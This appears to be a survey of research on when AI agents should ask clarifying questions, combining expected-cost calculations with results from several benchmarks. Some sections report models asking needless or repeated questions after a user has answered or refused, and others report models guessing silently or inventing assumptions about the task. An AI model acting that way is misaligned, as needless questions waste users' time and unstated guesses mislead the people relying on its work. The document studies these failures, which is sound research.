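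A human check can be quick. In *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies*, Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025) had professional linguists correct GPT-4o's translations into six languages. Correcting a translation took 7.1 minutes on average, compared with 16.8 for translating from scratch, and the overall quality was as good or better. In Armenian, where GPT-4o's drafts were among the worst, correcting them saved less than two minutes.

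Misreadings also become harder to find once other work relies on them. AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the doctor's notes, can repeat an interpreter's mistakes. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) used staged consultations in which an interpreter made 20 scripted mistakes. One scribe repeated 11 of them in its notes, and another repeated 12. In one scene, the doctor asked about black stools or bright-red blood, the interpreter left out the black stools, and the patient answered no. Both notes recorded that the patient had denied both symptoms, so a doctor relying on them later would not know that the patient never heard the question about black stools.

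An accurate medical note can still omit an interpreter's mistake. When the interpreter told a patient to take Tylenol every four hours instead of every six, both scribes recorded the doctor's instruction, every six hours. Someone reading the notes could not tell that the patient had heard "four".

### From single cases to frequency

The Ramirez case, the Facebook arrest and the asylum refusals affected real people, though the role of the misread word is sometimes uncertain. In the medical studies, experts judged what an error might do, and both Seibold and colleagues and Feinberg and colleagues point out that they did not measure what happened to patients. The benchmark errors only spoiled test questions, although similar mistakes could do damage in medical or legal work. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a French exam question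 in which a boy with breast growth became a female patient, and a Danish one in which 200 acres of land became 200 hectares, about two and a half times as much.

Famous cases cannot show how often misreadings cause harm, because people remember them for ending badly. The $71 million settlement shows how large a loss one misreading can contribute to, and the error studies measure how often translations go wrong. Estimating the average cost would also require the share of errors that nobody catches before someone acts on them, which neither the cases nor the studies provide.

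Well-known cases may also leave out some of the harm. Ramirez's family had a lawsuit and a researcher to establish what the doctors had misunderstood. But a parent who follows a bad Somali translation and brings a sicker child back to the hospital may never learn that the instructions were wrong.

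## When is a clarifying question worth its cost?

A clarifying question takes up the user's time even when it wasn't needed. Guessing avoids that delay but risks a misreading, which may do far more harm. An agent can weigh the delay against the risk if it has rough estimates of how likely it is to misread the instruction and how much harm that would do.

### Comparing a guess with a question

Let *p* be the probability of the likeliest reading and *L* the loss from acting on a wrong one. A best guess is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so on average:

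cost of guessing = (1 − *p*)*L*

Let *c* be the cost of asking, which covers the user's time, any irritation and any delay. Asking doesn't remove all the risk, because the user may skim the question or the agent may misunderstand the reply. If *e* is the chance that a misreading remains after the reply, then:

cost of asking = *c* + *eL*

The agent should ask when that costs less than guessing, which is when:

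(1 − *p* − *e*)*L* > *c*

The left side is the value of information, meaning how much the expected result improves if the agent learns what the user meant before it acts.

In the hotel request, "eventually" could mean "later" or "perhaps". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the agent gives "later" a probability of 0.8, and a wrong cancellation costs the user €300 because they have to rebook at a higher price. Suppose also that a question costs the user the equivalent of €2, and that the agent still misreads the request 2% of the time after the reply. Guessing "later" then costs 0.2 × 300 = €60 on average, while asking costs 2 + 0.02 × 300 = €8, so the agent should ask.

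Now suppose the user only wants a summary of the same sentence, and an error would cost €3. The agent is as unsure about "eventually" as before, but guessing costs €0.60 and asking costs €2.06, so it should guess.

With these values of *p*, *c* and *e*, asking is worthwhile if the loss exceeds 2 / 0.18, or about €11, so the agent doesn't need to know whether a wrong cancellation would cost €200 or €400.

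If a translation layer garbles the question or the reply so often that *e* reaches 0.2, asking leaves as many misreadings as guessing does. The question is then not worth asking, however large the loss from a misreading.

### Stating an assumption, or taking a step the user can undo

Hedging fits into the same comparison. Suppose the agent acts on the likeliest reading and states its assumption. Let *h* be the cost of reading and dealing with that statement, and *r* the share of wrong assumptions that the user fails to correct in time. Then:

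cost of hedging = *h* + (1 − *p*)*rL*

If *h* is €1 and one wrong assumption in ten is not corrected in time, hedging on the hotel request costs €7, slightly less than asking. This figure depends on a delay before the cancellation takes effect. If the hotel releases the room at once, every correction comes too late, so *r* is 1 and hedging costs €61.

*h* is above zero because people have to think about what the agent tells them. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) showed 48 people the results of an AI data analysis, either alone or next to results from other reasonable choices. Seeing the alternatives made people less likely to rely too heavily on one extreme result, but they reported more mental effort.

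An agent can also lower *L* by starting with a step the user can undo. Suppose the hotel restores cancelled bookings within a day for a €10 fee, and the user is sure to notice the mistake by then. *L* falls from €300 to €10, and guessing becomes slightly cheaper than asking. The table gives each response's expected cost in euros, using the same invented numbers.

| Task | Loss if wrong | Best guess | Clarifying question | Stated assumption |
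|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel, with no way back | 300 | 60 | 8 | 7 |
| Cancel, with restoration for a fee | 10 | 2 | 2.20 | 1.20 |
| Summarise the sentence | 3 | 0.60 | 2.06 | 1.06 |

The €7 is the least certain figure in the table. If users miss more than about 12% of wrong assumptions, it rises above the cost of asking.

### Horvitz's thresholds for asking and acting

Using one value for *L* hides the different costs of different mistakes. If the agent keeps the room when the user wanted to cancel, the loss might be a €50 late fee. Keeping the room then costs 0.8 × €50 = €40 on average, compared with €60 for cancelling. An agent that can't ask should therefore keep the room, even though the user probably wants to cancel.

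*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, sets out twelve principles for software in which the user and an automated assistant can each take the lead. Several concern ambiguity. When the assistant is uncertain about the user's goal, it should weigh the benefits and drawbacks of its options. It should ask about key uncertainties, but take into account that a question may bother the user needlessly. It should also limit the harm from poor guesses, and do less when it is less sure.

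Horvitz's example is LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft Outlook. It read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask, or fill in an appointment. If it couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week, which was useful without committing to a guess.

Horvitz assigns a value to each of four outcomes: acting or not acting, when the user does or does not want the action. If *q* is the probability that the user wants it, the expected value of acting is:

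*q* × (value of a wanted action) + (1 − *q*) × (value of an unwanted action)

A similar sum gives the expected value of doing nothing, and the agent should act when *q* is high enough that acting has the higher expected value. In the hotel example, with losses of €300 and €50, *q* must be above 300 / 350, or about 86%.

Asking is usually better than taking an unwanted action but worse than taking a wanted one, so it is the best choice for middle values of *q*. If asking costs €8, as in the first calculation, the agent should do nothing when *q* is below 16%, cancel when it is above 97%, and ask in between.

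These thresholds depend on the situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is focused on other work, so the assistant should be more certain before it acts. When the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the threshold is lower. LookOut's users could set the thresholds themselves.

### Why uncertainty alone is a poor trigger

Some methods leave out the loss and consider only how unsure the system is about what the user meant. The usual measure is entropy, which is zero when one reading is certain and rises as the probability spreads over more readings. The hotel cancellation and the summary each have two readings at 80% and 20%, so both have an entropy of 0.72 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. A system that asks whenever entropy passes a fixed level will ask in both cases or in neither, although only the cancellation justifies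 a question.

Intent-Sim, the method in *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2025), is a careful version of this approach. The model writes a clarifying question and then answers it ten times as if it were the user. Another model groups the answers that mean the same thing, and the entropy of the groups is the score. In one example, the model had to translate the English sentence "There, on the trunk" into French. It asked what type of trunk was meant. In 60% of the simulated answers it was the back of a car, and in 40% it was a storage chest.

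Intent-Sim simulates a user's answers to a clarifying question and scores how much they differ, which helps to distinguish an ambiguous request from a gap in the model's knowledge. A model that doesn't know the French for a word may produce several different translations, but asking the user what the word means won't supply the French. If the English is clear, the simulated answers should agree and the score should stay low. The developer then decides how high the score must be before the system asks, or what share of requests it may ask about. In tests on GPT-3 and LLaMA-2, which are now old models, Intent-Sim was often better than simpler measures at identifying when to ask.

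Entropy can also help a system choose between questions. A question's expected information gain is how much it should reduce entropy on average. In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) had a model list possible solutions to a task, draft five questions, and work out how each solution would answer them. The system then asked the question that split the solutions most evenly. If eight solutions are equally likely, a yes-or-no question that divides them four and four gains 1 bit, while one that separates one solution from the other seven gains 0.54 bits.

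In a game of guessing animals, this method identified the animal sooner than letting the model pick a question directly. It worked better when it treated all the listed animals as equally likely than when it used the model's own probabilities, which is a reason for caution about any rule that depends on *p*. But equal weights would work poorly for deciding whether to ask at all, because a far-fetched reading would count as much as the obvious one. Kobalczyk and colleagues leave open how a system should decide when to stop asking.

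*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) uses a related measure for agents that call tools. It scores a question by how far the user's answer shifts the model's probabilities towards the user's real goal.

Learning a fact is useful only if it could change what the agent does. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 43 planning tasks built around this point. The agent receives a request and incomplete records, and a simulated operator knows the missing facts. In one task, an agent plans rides for two vehicles without knowing that vehicle 1 must return by 10:00 and vehicle 2 by 10:40. The two deadlines look equally important to the agent, but an optimisation program shows that only the deadline for vehicle 1 changes the best plan.

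A fact can affect the result without being worth asking about. In a sweet-making task, using the true price of glucose syrup lowered the maximum profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but did not change the best recipe.

When current models ask questions, they barely distinguish facts that matter from facts that don't. Three of the four models tested asked questions regularly. Before submitting a first plan, these three uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of similar facts that changed nothing. On one group of large tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task but learned only 37% of the relevant facts.

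### Estimating what a question is worth

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, restore the loss term. They say an agent should weigh how ambiguous the request is, how serious a wrong action would be, and how much effort a question requires of the user. These correspond roughly to 1 − *p*, *L* and *c*.

Their agent assigns a probability to each goal the user might have. For each possible question, it simulates the answers, revises the probabilities, and works out how good its best action would then be. The question's value is the average improvement over acting immediately. The agent asks the question with the highest value after subtracting its cost, and acts once no question is worth asking.

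One experiment combined two guessing games with the same penalty per question. Identifying an animal earned 1 point, and diagnosing a disease from a real patient's conversation with a doctor earned 10. An agent that stops asking questions at a fixed level of confidence ignores that difference. In one example, the value-of-information agent kept asking about a disease for several rounds after the fixed-confidence agent had stopped.

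Across four kinds of task, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the value-of-information method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It did worse when the penalty for asking a question was high. At the highest penalty tested in the guessing games, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. With accurate estimates it would have asked nothing, so it probably overestimated how much its questions would help.

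Acting can also reveal what a user meant, because a user who gets the wrong answer can often say so. The usual calculation leaves this out by assuming that acting ends the conversation. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, September 2026) presents REVOIR, a method that takes this into account.

In the question-answering version of REVOIR, a language model proposes five things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. It drafts five questions, simulates a reply to each one under each meaning, and estimates how good its answer would be after each reply. It also estimates the value of answering now, including what it would learn if the user corrected it. REVOIR asks its best question only if the estimated value of asking is higher than that of answering now, after accounting for costs.

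On ambiguous questions drawn from AmbigQA, a small Llama model using REVOIR asked about two questions on average and scored 0.537 for correctness. Answering immediately scored 0.495, and an agent that already had the right answer and only rephrased it scored 0.619. Asking about two questions closed roughly a third of the gap between those two scores. A version that used information gain instead of expected answer quality asked up to nine questions and scored no higher than 0.540.

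When simulated users could correct wrong answers, REVOIR needed the fewest questions and corrections in total of the methods tested with this model. In cooking tasks where users had unstated preferences, it satisfied 56% to 59% of those preferences when it had examples of other users' preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. More reasoning did not replace the calculation, since GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at higher reasoning settings.

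These results depend on the penalties the researchers set for asking questions. The question-answering tests penalized a question only if it exceeded a word limit, so a short but annoying interruption carried no penalty. The cooking tasks applied a very small fixed penalty to each question.

The users were also simulated, and real people may correct an agent less helpfully. Tang, Fan and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in their planning tasks. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact needed to fix it, compared with 7% from an ordinary simulated user. An agent that expects full corrections will act too readily if people often say only that the plan is wrong.

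### Ranking missing details in long tasks

Simulating many conversations takes a lot of computing, and a long task may leave dozens of details open. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, use a cruder calculation to find the details that matter most. A model reads a complete set of instructions and gives each detail two ratings of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is whether the task would fail without the detail, and guessability is whether an agent could infer it from context. Then:

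priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

A summary by Pu, Lee and Denton (2026) uses "recoverability" to mean guessability, or whether the agent can work out the missing detail. The term does not refer to whether anyone can undo a mistake.

The formula has the same form as (1 − *p*)*L*, with guessability in place of *p* and criticality in place of *L*. An essential file name that the agent can find by opening the folder has a priority of 0. The recipient of a confidential report has a priority of 1 if the agent can't tell who it should be. The formula doesn't include the cost of asking, so it can rank questions but can't determine when to stop asking them.

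Pu and colleagues used the ratings to choose which details to remove from tasks, then ran agents on the incomplete versions to see whether they failed. They also varied what they told the agent about the user. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told that the user was present and waiting to answer, it asked 266 questions in 300 runs, and its score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points. When it was told that the user was a busy executive, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. The extra 142 questions added about 9 points, which is less than half the gain per question in the busy-executive runs. Whether they were worth asking depends on *c*, which the study does not measure.

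These tasks had missing details rather than words with several meanings, so they are indirect evidence about ambiguity. A more relevant finding is that vague wording could cause more trouble than a missing detail, as in the ClarEval programming tasks. When Pu and colleagues replaced a detail with a phrase such as "the file", agents often made confident but wrong assumptions.

### When the numbers are wrong

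The rule depends on an accurate estimate of *p*. A model is well calibrated if the readings to which it assigns 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. Suppose a model assigns 99% probability to "later" when the true probability is 80%. The rule then gives asking a negative value, because the estimated 1% risk of guessing wrong is smaller than the 2% risk of misunderstanding the reply. The agent therefore guesses, based on an expected loss of €3 when the true expected loss is €60.

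Dong and colleagues found their models reasonably well calibrated when guessing animals but less so when diagnosing diseases. They did not compare languages. Calibration is probably worse in languages with little training text, where models misunderstand more questions, but this needs testing in each language.

An agent can avoid relying on *p* by planning for the worst case. Tang, Fan and colleagues measure the value of a missing fact by how much the safest plan could still lose without it. In the hotel example, cancelling could lose €300 and keeping the room €50, so keeping it is safer and up to €50 is at stake. That justifies a €2 question without any estimate of what the user probably meant. But an agent that ignored probability altogether would also ask about absurd readings whenever the stakes were high.

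A reading that the model never generates is a harder problem, because it gets a probability of zero. REVOIR considers only the five meanings its model generates, so if "perhaps" isn't among them, more simulation won't lead it to ask about that meaning. Intent-Sim has the same weakness, because its simulated users are limited to the senses the model has learned.

A developer could reserve some probability for a meaning that isn't on the list. With 5% set aside and €300 at stake, asking is worth (0.05 − 0.02) × 300 = €9, enough to justify a €2 question. The question would have to be open, such as "What would you like me to do with the booking, and when?", because the agent can't offer a meaning that isn't on its list. The 5% is a guess, which the developer might base on how often the system has misread similar requests in the user's language.

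REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can also undervalue a question that becomes useful only in combination with another. In the ride-planning task, a 25-minute limit on each ride made no difference to an agent that knew only the records, but it changed the best plan once the agent knew the other hidden facts.

The loss is often hard to estimate, because the agent may not know the hotel's refund terms or how much the trip matters to the user. Sometimes the agent can read the cancellation policy, which takes almost none of the user's time and may show that the loss is far above or far below the €11 at which asking becomes worthwhile.

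## What happens when models ask more, and what makes a question useful?

The hotel booking calculations assumed that a question costs €2 and that the reply nearly always settles what the user meant. Whether these assumptions hold depends on how the agent asks. After a vague question, the agent may need two more rounds before it learns anything, and each round adds to the user's cost. A model that asks more often is therefore better only if its questions are good enough.

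### Telling a model to ask

Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, tested what happens when a developer simply tells a model to ask. They took ambiguous requests from AmbigQA, AMBROSIA and the chart-request collection nvBench 2.0. For each request, they listed the few facts that single out one reading. If a request concerns the performance of senior staff, the list might specify how to measure performance, whether "senior" means age, rank or length of service, and where the cut-off lies.

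A simulated user, given only this list, then talks to the model. When the model gives an answer, the user points out any listed fact that the answer gets wrong. When the model asks a question, the user supplies the matching fact, or says "Please proceed with your best judgment" if nothing on the list matches. The conversation ends when the answer fits the whole list, or after ten turns.

Dutta and colleagues count three faults likely to annoy a real person: wrong assumptions that the user has to correct because the model never asked, questions that repeat something already asked or settled, and questions about things the user has no preference on. An irrelevant question is penalized less early in the conversation, when the model has little information.

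They tested GPT-5.4 with five strategies. With no instruction, it usually answered straight away. "Always ask" told it that the requests were ambiguous and that it should clarify everything first and assume nothing. Self-Ask made it consider whether it needed a follow-up question, and Intent-Sim made it ask when its simulated users' answers differed enough. The fifth strategy was a refined prompt. The table gives the results on AmbigQA, with averages per conversation in the middle columns.

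| Strategy | Turns | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions | Conversations with no fault (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1.90 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 31.8 |
| Self-Ask | 1.96 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 30.3 |
| Intent-Sim | 1.85 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 29.6 |
| Always ask | 4.20 | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 24.6 |
| Refined prompt | 2.10 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 39.5 |

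Telling the model to ask questions reduced wrong assumptions by about two-thirds but more than doubled the length of the conversation. The model also repeated itself nearly twice per conversation. Some of the repetition came from splitting a settled point into ever finer ones, and some came from asking the user to confirm what the model had already understood.

The same instruction did even more harm on AMBROSIA, where the share of faultless conversations fell from 36.0% to 17.4%. It helped on nvBench 2.0, where the share rose from 19.9% to 29.6%. A chart request leaves only a few things open, such as which column goes on which axis, so a clarifying question is more likely to address one of them. A model could ask about far more things when the user's request is a factual question about the world.

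To write the refined prompt, Dutta and colleagues had an AI coding tool review 600 of GPT-5.4's conversations, half with no instruction and half with the instruction "always ask", and turn the recurring mistakes into eight rules. The model should ask only about real ambiguities, put all its questions in one message, and accept each answer as final without subdividing it. It should not silently choose the best-known reading, drop a condition the user stated, or mistake sample data for the full set. It should follow established conventions without asking.

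This prompt produced the most conversations without a fault on all three benchmarks, and its gain on AmbigQA is much larger than the variation between repeated runs. The gain is still modest, since three in five conversations contained a fault and wrong assumptions fell only from 0.81 to 0.68. The 600 conversations also came from the benchmarks used in the comparison, so the rules may suit those tasks better than others.

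Every request in the test was ambiguous, and both the refined prompt and "always ask" told the model so. The results can't show how often either would make it question a clear request. The rules also conflict over false friends. "Eventually" has an established meaning in English, so the model should go ahead under the rule about conventions but ask under the rule against the best-known reading. It would need some knowledge of German, and of the user, to choose between them.

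### What a simulated user cannot show

GPT-5.4's final accuracy on AmbigQA stayed between 59.8% and 65.7% whatever the strategy, because the simulated user kept correcting it. A real person may not notice that an agent has acted on a wrong assumption, for example by deleting two contacts instead of one. Real people also misread questions and lose patience. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that the three faults they use may not reflect how dissatisfied a real user would be.

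The model that plays the user can also affect the score. Dutta and colleagues compared their restricted user with an ordinary simulated user, a language model instructed to act as the user. GPT-5.4 got 63.2% of tasks right when GPT-5 played the ordinary user, but 45.4% when Phi-4, a small open model, played it. With the restricted user, the two scores were within a point of each other. A result from an ordinary simulated user may therefore depend as much on the simulator as on the model under test.

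Simulated users can also be less helpful than people. In *ClarQ-LLM* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2024), a model has to get all the details of a task, such as a pizza order, from a partner. When GPT-4 asked "Is there anything else I need to know?", human partners typically supplied an important detail it had missed. The simulated partner had instructions not to, because otherwise a model could pass by repeating the question. GPT-4 completed 37.7% of the English tasks with human partners and 29.6% with the simulated one. A catch-all question can therefore work with a helpful person, but that person has to figure out what the model is missing.

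The benchmarks count the questions a model asks, but a simulated user answers the fifth as readily as the first, so none of these figures measures how many questions real users will tolerate. A direct test would give people with real ambiguous requests an agent that asks no questions, one question or several, and record who answers, who leaves and who comes back the next day.

Evidence from human conversation suggests that questions asked in writing risk going unanswered. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* found that attempts to clear up misunderstandings there were, in the words of its full title, "widely initiated but often uncompleted." Reddit users are strangers with no obligation to reply, so a user waiting for a hotel cancellation has more reason to answer. An agent that asks by text should still know what it will do if no answer comes, and keeping the room is the safer choice.

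### Training models to ask

Developers can also change a model's default behaviour through training. In ordinary preference training, raters may score a complete answer based on a guess above a question, because they never see what the question would have led to.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, judge a question by the answers that follow it. They simulate several users who type the same words but want different answers. Each user replies to the model's question, and the model then answers each one. The question's score is the share of users who get the answer they wanted. A direct answer's score is the share of users who wanted it, and a tie goes to the direct answer.

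Their example of an ambiguous word is "football", which GPT-4 and Gemini both assumed meant one sport. Suppose three people ask for last night's football results, and two mean soccer and one means American football. Giving the soccer results scores two-thirds. Asking which sport they mean can score 1. Asking whether they want a long or a short summary still leaves the model guessing the sport, so it scores two-thirds at best, and ties go to the direct answer. If all three people mean soccer, the direct answer is again preferred, because asking can't improve the score.

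Three small open models trained this way gave answers that matched users' intentions 4 to 5% better, by F1 score, than the same models with ordinary preference training. They were also 3% more accurate in deciding whether to ask. These are small gains on short factual questions with models that are now old. They lend some support to Su and Cardie's suggestion that training rewards discourage questions, since changing which responses were rewarded improved how the models asked. The experiment doesn't separate noticing an ambiguity from mentioning it.

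A more recent method also rewards the content of each question. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, start from questions with known answers. A language model removes or blurs some essential facts and lists what it took out. If a medical question loses the patient's age and history, for instance, both go on the list. The model in training then has a short conversation with a second model, which plays the user and awards these points:

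| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Before the last turn: answers | −2.0 |
| Before the last turn: asks about nothing on the list | −0.8 |
| Before the last turn: asks about part of the list | 0.8 |
| Before the last turn: asks about the whole list | 1.0 |
| On the last turn: answers correctly | 1.0 |
| On the last turn: answers wrongly | −1.0 |
| On the last turn: is still asking | −2.0 |

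The scheme discourages generic questions, which target nothing on the list, and slightly favours asking everything at once. Training with it raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on incomplete questions from 33.2% to 61.5%, above GPT-4.1 (49.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (56.7%), which had no such training. When the trained model gave an answer, it had obtained every missing fact 67.9% of the time, compared with 21.4% before training.

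In a separate set of tasks, the original model answered every clear request without asking a question, but the trained model did so only 62.5% of the time. Every score on those requests is a multiple of one-eighth, which suggests that there were only eight of them, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. An increase in unnecessary questions is plausible, though, because every training question had something missing and the model lost two points whenever it answered before the last turn. It never had a reason to answer a clear question immediately. Zhang and Choi's rule that a direct answer wins ties guards against this problem.

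The model that awarded the points also marked the tests, so the trained model may partly have learned to give answers that this particular judge scores highly. Zhao and colleagues checked some of the marking with other judges and found the verdicts on final answers stable. One result still looks too good for a model with 7 billion parameters. A second version, trained to correct false claims, scored 99.2% on a set of medical exam questions, compared with 94.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

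### When the user doesn't cooperate

Most of these methods assume that a good question gets a good reply. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) simulates six kinds of user. One gives a precise reply and another refuses to say more. The other four are vague, go off topic, contradict themselves or state something false. Under the benchmark's rules, a model should answer after a precise reply or a refusal, and otherwise keep asking. The table shows the percentage of correct choices by five of the ten models for four of the six kinds of user.

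| Model | Precise | Vague | Contradictory | Refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69.2 | 81.9 | 82.0 | 40.7 |
| o3 | 55.9 | 73.3 | 68.1 | 56.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.7 | 95.5 | 97.4 | 14.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.8 | 94.8 | 91.9 | 35.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96.6 | 36.5 | 42.4 | 72.9 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 look excellent with vague users mainly because they nearly always ask again, even after a precise reply. The small Qwen model tends not to ask again. Seven of the ten models kept asking questions more than half the time after the user had refused to say more. In this table, needless asking is as common as the problem Luo and colleagues emphasise, which is that models answer too soon as a conversation goes on.

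Adding steps to guess the type of user and track what is still unresolved raised a small Llama model's average from 71.2% to 88.4%. The model chose from the same six user types that the benchmark uses, and real users won't fit these types so neatly.

The labels suit requests for information better than requests for action. If a user who asked for film suggestions says "just pick something", the model should do so. But if the traveller says "just do it" when the agent asks about "eventually", a wrong cancellation still costs €300. Asking again is pointless after that refusal, but cancelling is no safer, so the agent should take the less risky step.

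### Can searching replace asking?

An agent can often look something up instead of asking the user. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examines how far searching can replace asking, using DiscoBench, a set of 211 research questions built mainly in Chinese. Each question takes several searches that build on one another, and up to three steps are ambiguous. For example, a description may fit several people, or a ranking may depend on a criterion the user never named. One wrong choice misdirects every later search.

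Across nine models, agents that searched and then asked the user got 93.4% of the ambiguous steps right. Those that guessed directly got 56.5%, and those that searched repeatedly before guessing got 51.9%. Tao and colleagues suggest that an agent that keeps searching has often already found several candidates but fails to ask the user which one is right.

The 93.4% partly reflects the design, because the simulated user always had a clue that would settle the step. The figures also don't prove that extra searching does harm, since the agents decided when to search again and may have done so on the harder steps. But the large gap between asking and guessing appeared in every model, because searching can turn up three people who fit a description, and only the user knows which one they meant.

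*InteractComp* (2025) found a similar result with deliberately ambiguous search questions. The best of 17 models answered 13.73% correctly, compared with 71.50% when it had the full context. Forcing models to interact with the user greatly improved their accuracy.

Models still need to search. Without a search tool, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on DiscoBench fell from 40.8% to 19.9%, and another leading model's fell from 43.1% to 2.4%. Searching also helps them ask better questions. If the hotel agent finds a second reservation for the same night, it can ask a question that the user can answer in one word: "You also have a room at the Station Hotel that night. Should I cancel this one?"

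Reminding the models that requests might be ambiguous made them ask more, but their average accuracy on whole questions rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%. Claude Opus 4.7 asked nearly twice as often and scored slightly lower. Models that asked more often did not necessarily ask better questions. Without the reminder, Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07 questions per task, but 89.5% of them moved the search forward. MiniMax-M2.7 asked 0.61 per task, and 60.7% of them did.

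### Questions that get nowhere

In some of ClarEval's programming tasks, Li and colleagues replaced an exact term with an everyday one, such as "organize" instead of "sort". GPT-4o wrote correct code for 89.0% of tasks when it had all the details, but for only 6.7% when a term was vague.

The most common failure in a single reply was to guess without saying so. For example, a model told to "clean up" some data might delete every row with a missing value when the user only wanted consistent spelling. Other models invented a condition, such as that the data was already sorted, and said they would assume it. The user can see such an assumption, but it may have no basis in the request.

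A third group asked something generic, such as "Can you provide more details?" The user then knows that something is unclear but not what. The user has already written a request that seemed complete, and may well repeat it in different words.

Models also differed in how they spread their questions across turns. When told to organize a list by "id", GPT-5-Coder asked in one message whether this meant sorting and, if so, in which direction. Qwen2.5-Coder first asked how the items were structured, then how to handle the "id", and took three turns to reach the sorting order. On average, GPT-5-Coder needed 1.5 turns to obtain a missing detail and Qwen2.5-Coder needed 2.4.

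A question can also leave an ambiguity unresolved when it asks the user to confirm a summary. In ClarQ-LLM, models sometimes ended a pizza order by asking the customer to confirm a list that still contained "10-inch or 12-inch". The customer said yes, and the models treated the order as complete without knowing the size. Gan and colleagues told their simulated customer to behave this way, but a real customer skimming a long message could easily do the same.

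Readers are more likely to skim long messages. In ClarQ-LLM's English tasks, GPT-4o's messages were about nine times as long as those of the student who did the same job. The student completed 85% of the tasks, while GPT-4o completed 48.5%.

### How people ask each other

People often clear up misunderstandings in conversation, and they do it in similar ways across very different languages. In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) studied about 48 hours of informal conversation in twelve languages, including Mandarin, Russian, Lao, Argentine Sign Language and Siwu, which is spoken in Ghana. They found 2,053 cases in which a listener signalled a problem and the speaker fixed it, about one every 1.4 minutes.

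In every language, listeners had three main ways to signal a problem. They could make an open request such as "Huh?", which leaves the speaker to work out what went wrong. They could ask about one part, as in "Who?" Or they could offer an interpretation for the speaker to confirm, as in "She had a boy?" Offering an interpretation takes the most effort from the listener and the least from the speaker, who can just say "yeah."

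Listeners generally asked the most specific question they could. They were much more likely to say "Huh?" when there was noise, when two people spoke at once, or when they were busy with something else. If the first question didn't solve the problem, the next tended to be more specific. The question and its answer together were, on average, no longer than the remark they repaired.

Like "Huh?", the question "Can you provide more details?" doesn't identify what is unclear. People often say "Huh?" because noise or distraction made them miss something, but a model receives the complete written text, so it can normally say which part is unclear and what that part might mean. An open request makes sense when the text itself is garbled, or when the model suspects a reading that it can't name.

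The comparison is limited because the recordings are of families and friends, and many of the problems involved mishearing rather than ambiguity. People who don't mind repeating or clarifying a remark every minute or two among friends might not accept software that asks them to do so as often. The study is therefore better evidence for what kind of question to ask than for how many to ask.

### Asking about "eventually"

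"Which sense of 'eventually' do you mean?" is a better question than "Huh?" because it identifies the unclear word. *On the division of labor in the maintenance of intersubjectivity*, a study of repair in Vietnamese, quotes a standard list of five ways to signal trouble in English. The question about "eventually" resembles the third, which is to repeat part of the remark and add a question word. The fifth is to offer an interpretation.

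The question fails for the German traveller because it assumes knowledge of English that the traveller lacks. Someone who believes that "eventually" means "perhaps" knows only that one sense, and will probably reply "the normal one". An English speaker would give the same reply but mean "in the end", so the agent would have taken up the user's time without learning which meaning was intended.

The question "Should I cancel now, or wait until you decide?" is about actions, so the user doesn't have to know why the agent is in doubt or that the word has a German lookalike. An undecided traveller will choose to wait.

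The wording is not perfect, since a user who meant "later" has already decided to cancel but doesn't want the room cancelled today. Such a user would probably reply "Cancel it, but not before Friday", which still tells the agent what to do. If a slightly longer question is acceptable, "Have you decided to cancel, and if so, on what date?" covers both cases.

Zhang and Choi's scoring method suggests a simple check for any draft question. A developer could write down how a user with each reading would reply. If the replies are the same, as with "Shall I eventually cancel it?", the question is useless.

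The same approach works when the senses belong to different fields or countries. An agent asked to "table the parking motion" can ask whether the committee should discuss it on Thursday or put it off. If a manager asks for "the significant differences between our two branches", the agent can ask whether they want the largest differences or those unlikely to be due to chance. If the instruction is "Book a coach", it is enough to ask "A bus or a trainer?"

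### Which language to ask in

ClarQ-LLM has its tasks in both Chinese and English, and models were not consistently better at gathering details in either language. GPT-4o completed 50.8% of the tasks in Chinese and 48.5% in English. GPT-4, working with human partners, did better in Chinese under one set-up and in English under the other. The human comparison is a single student per language, who completed 80% in Chinese and 85% in English.

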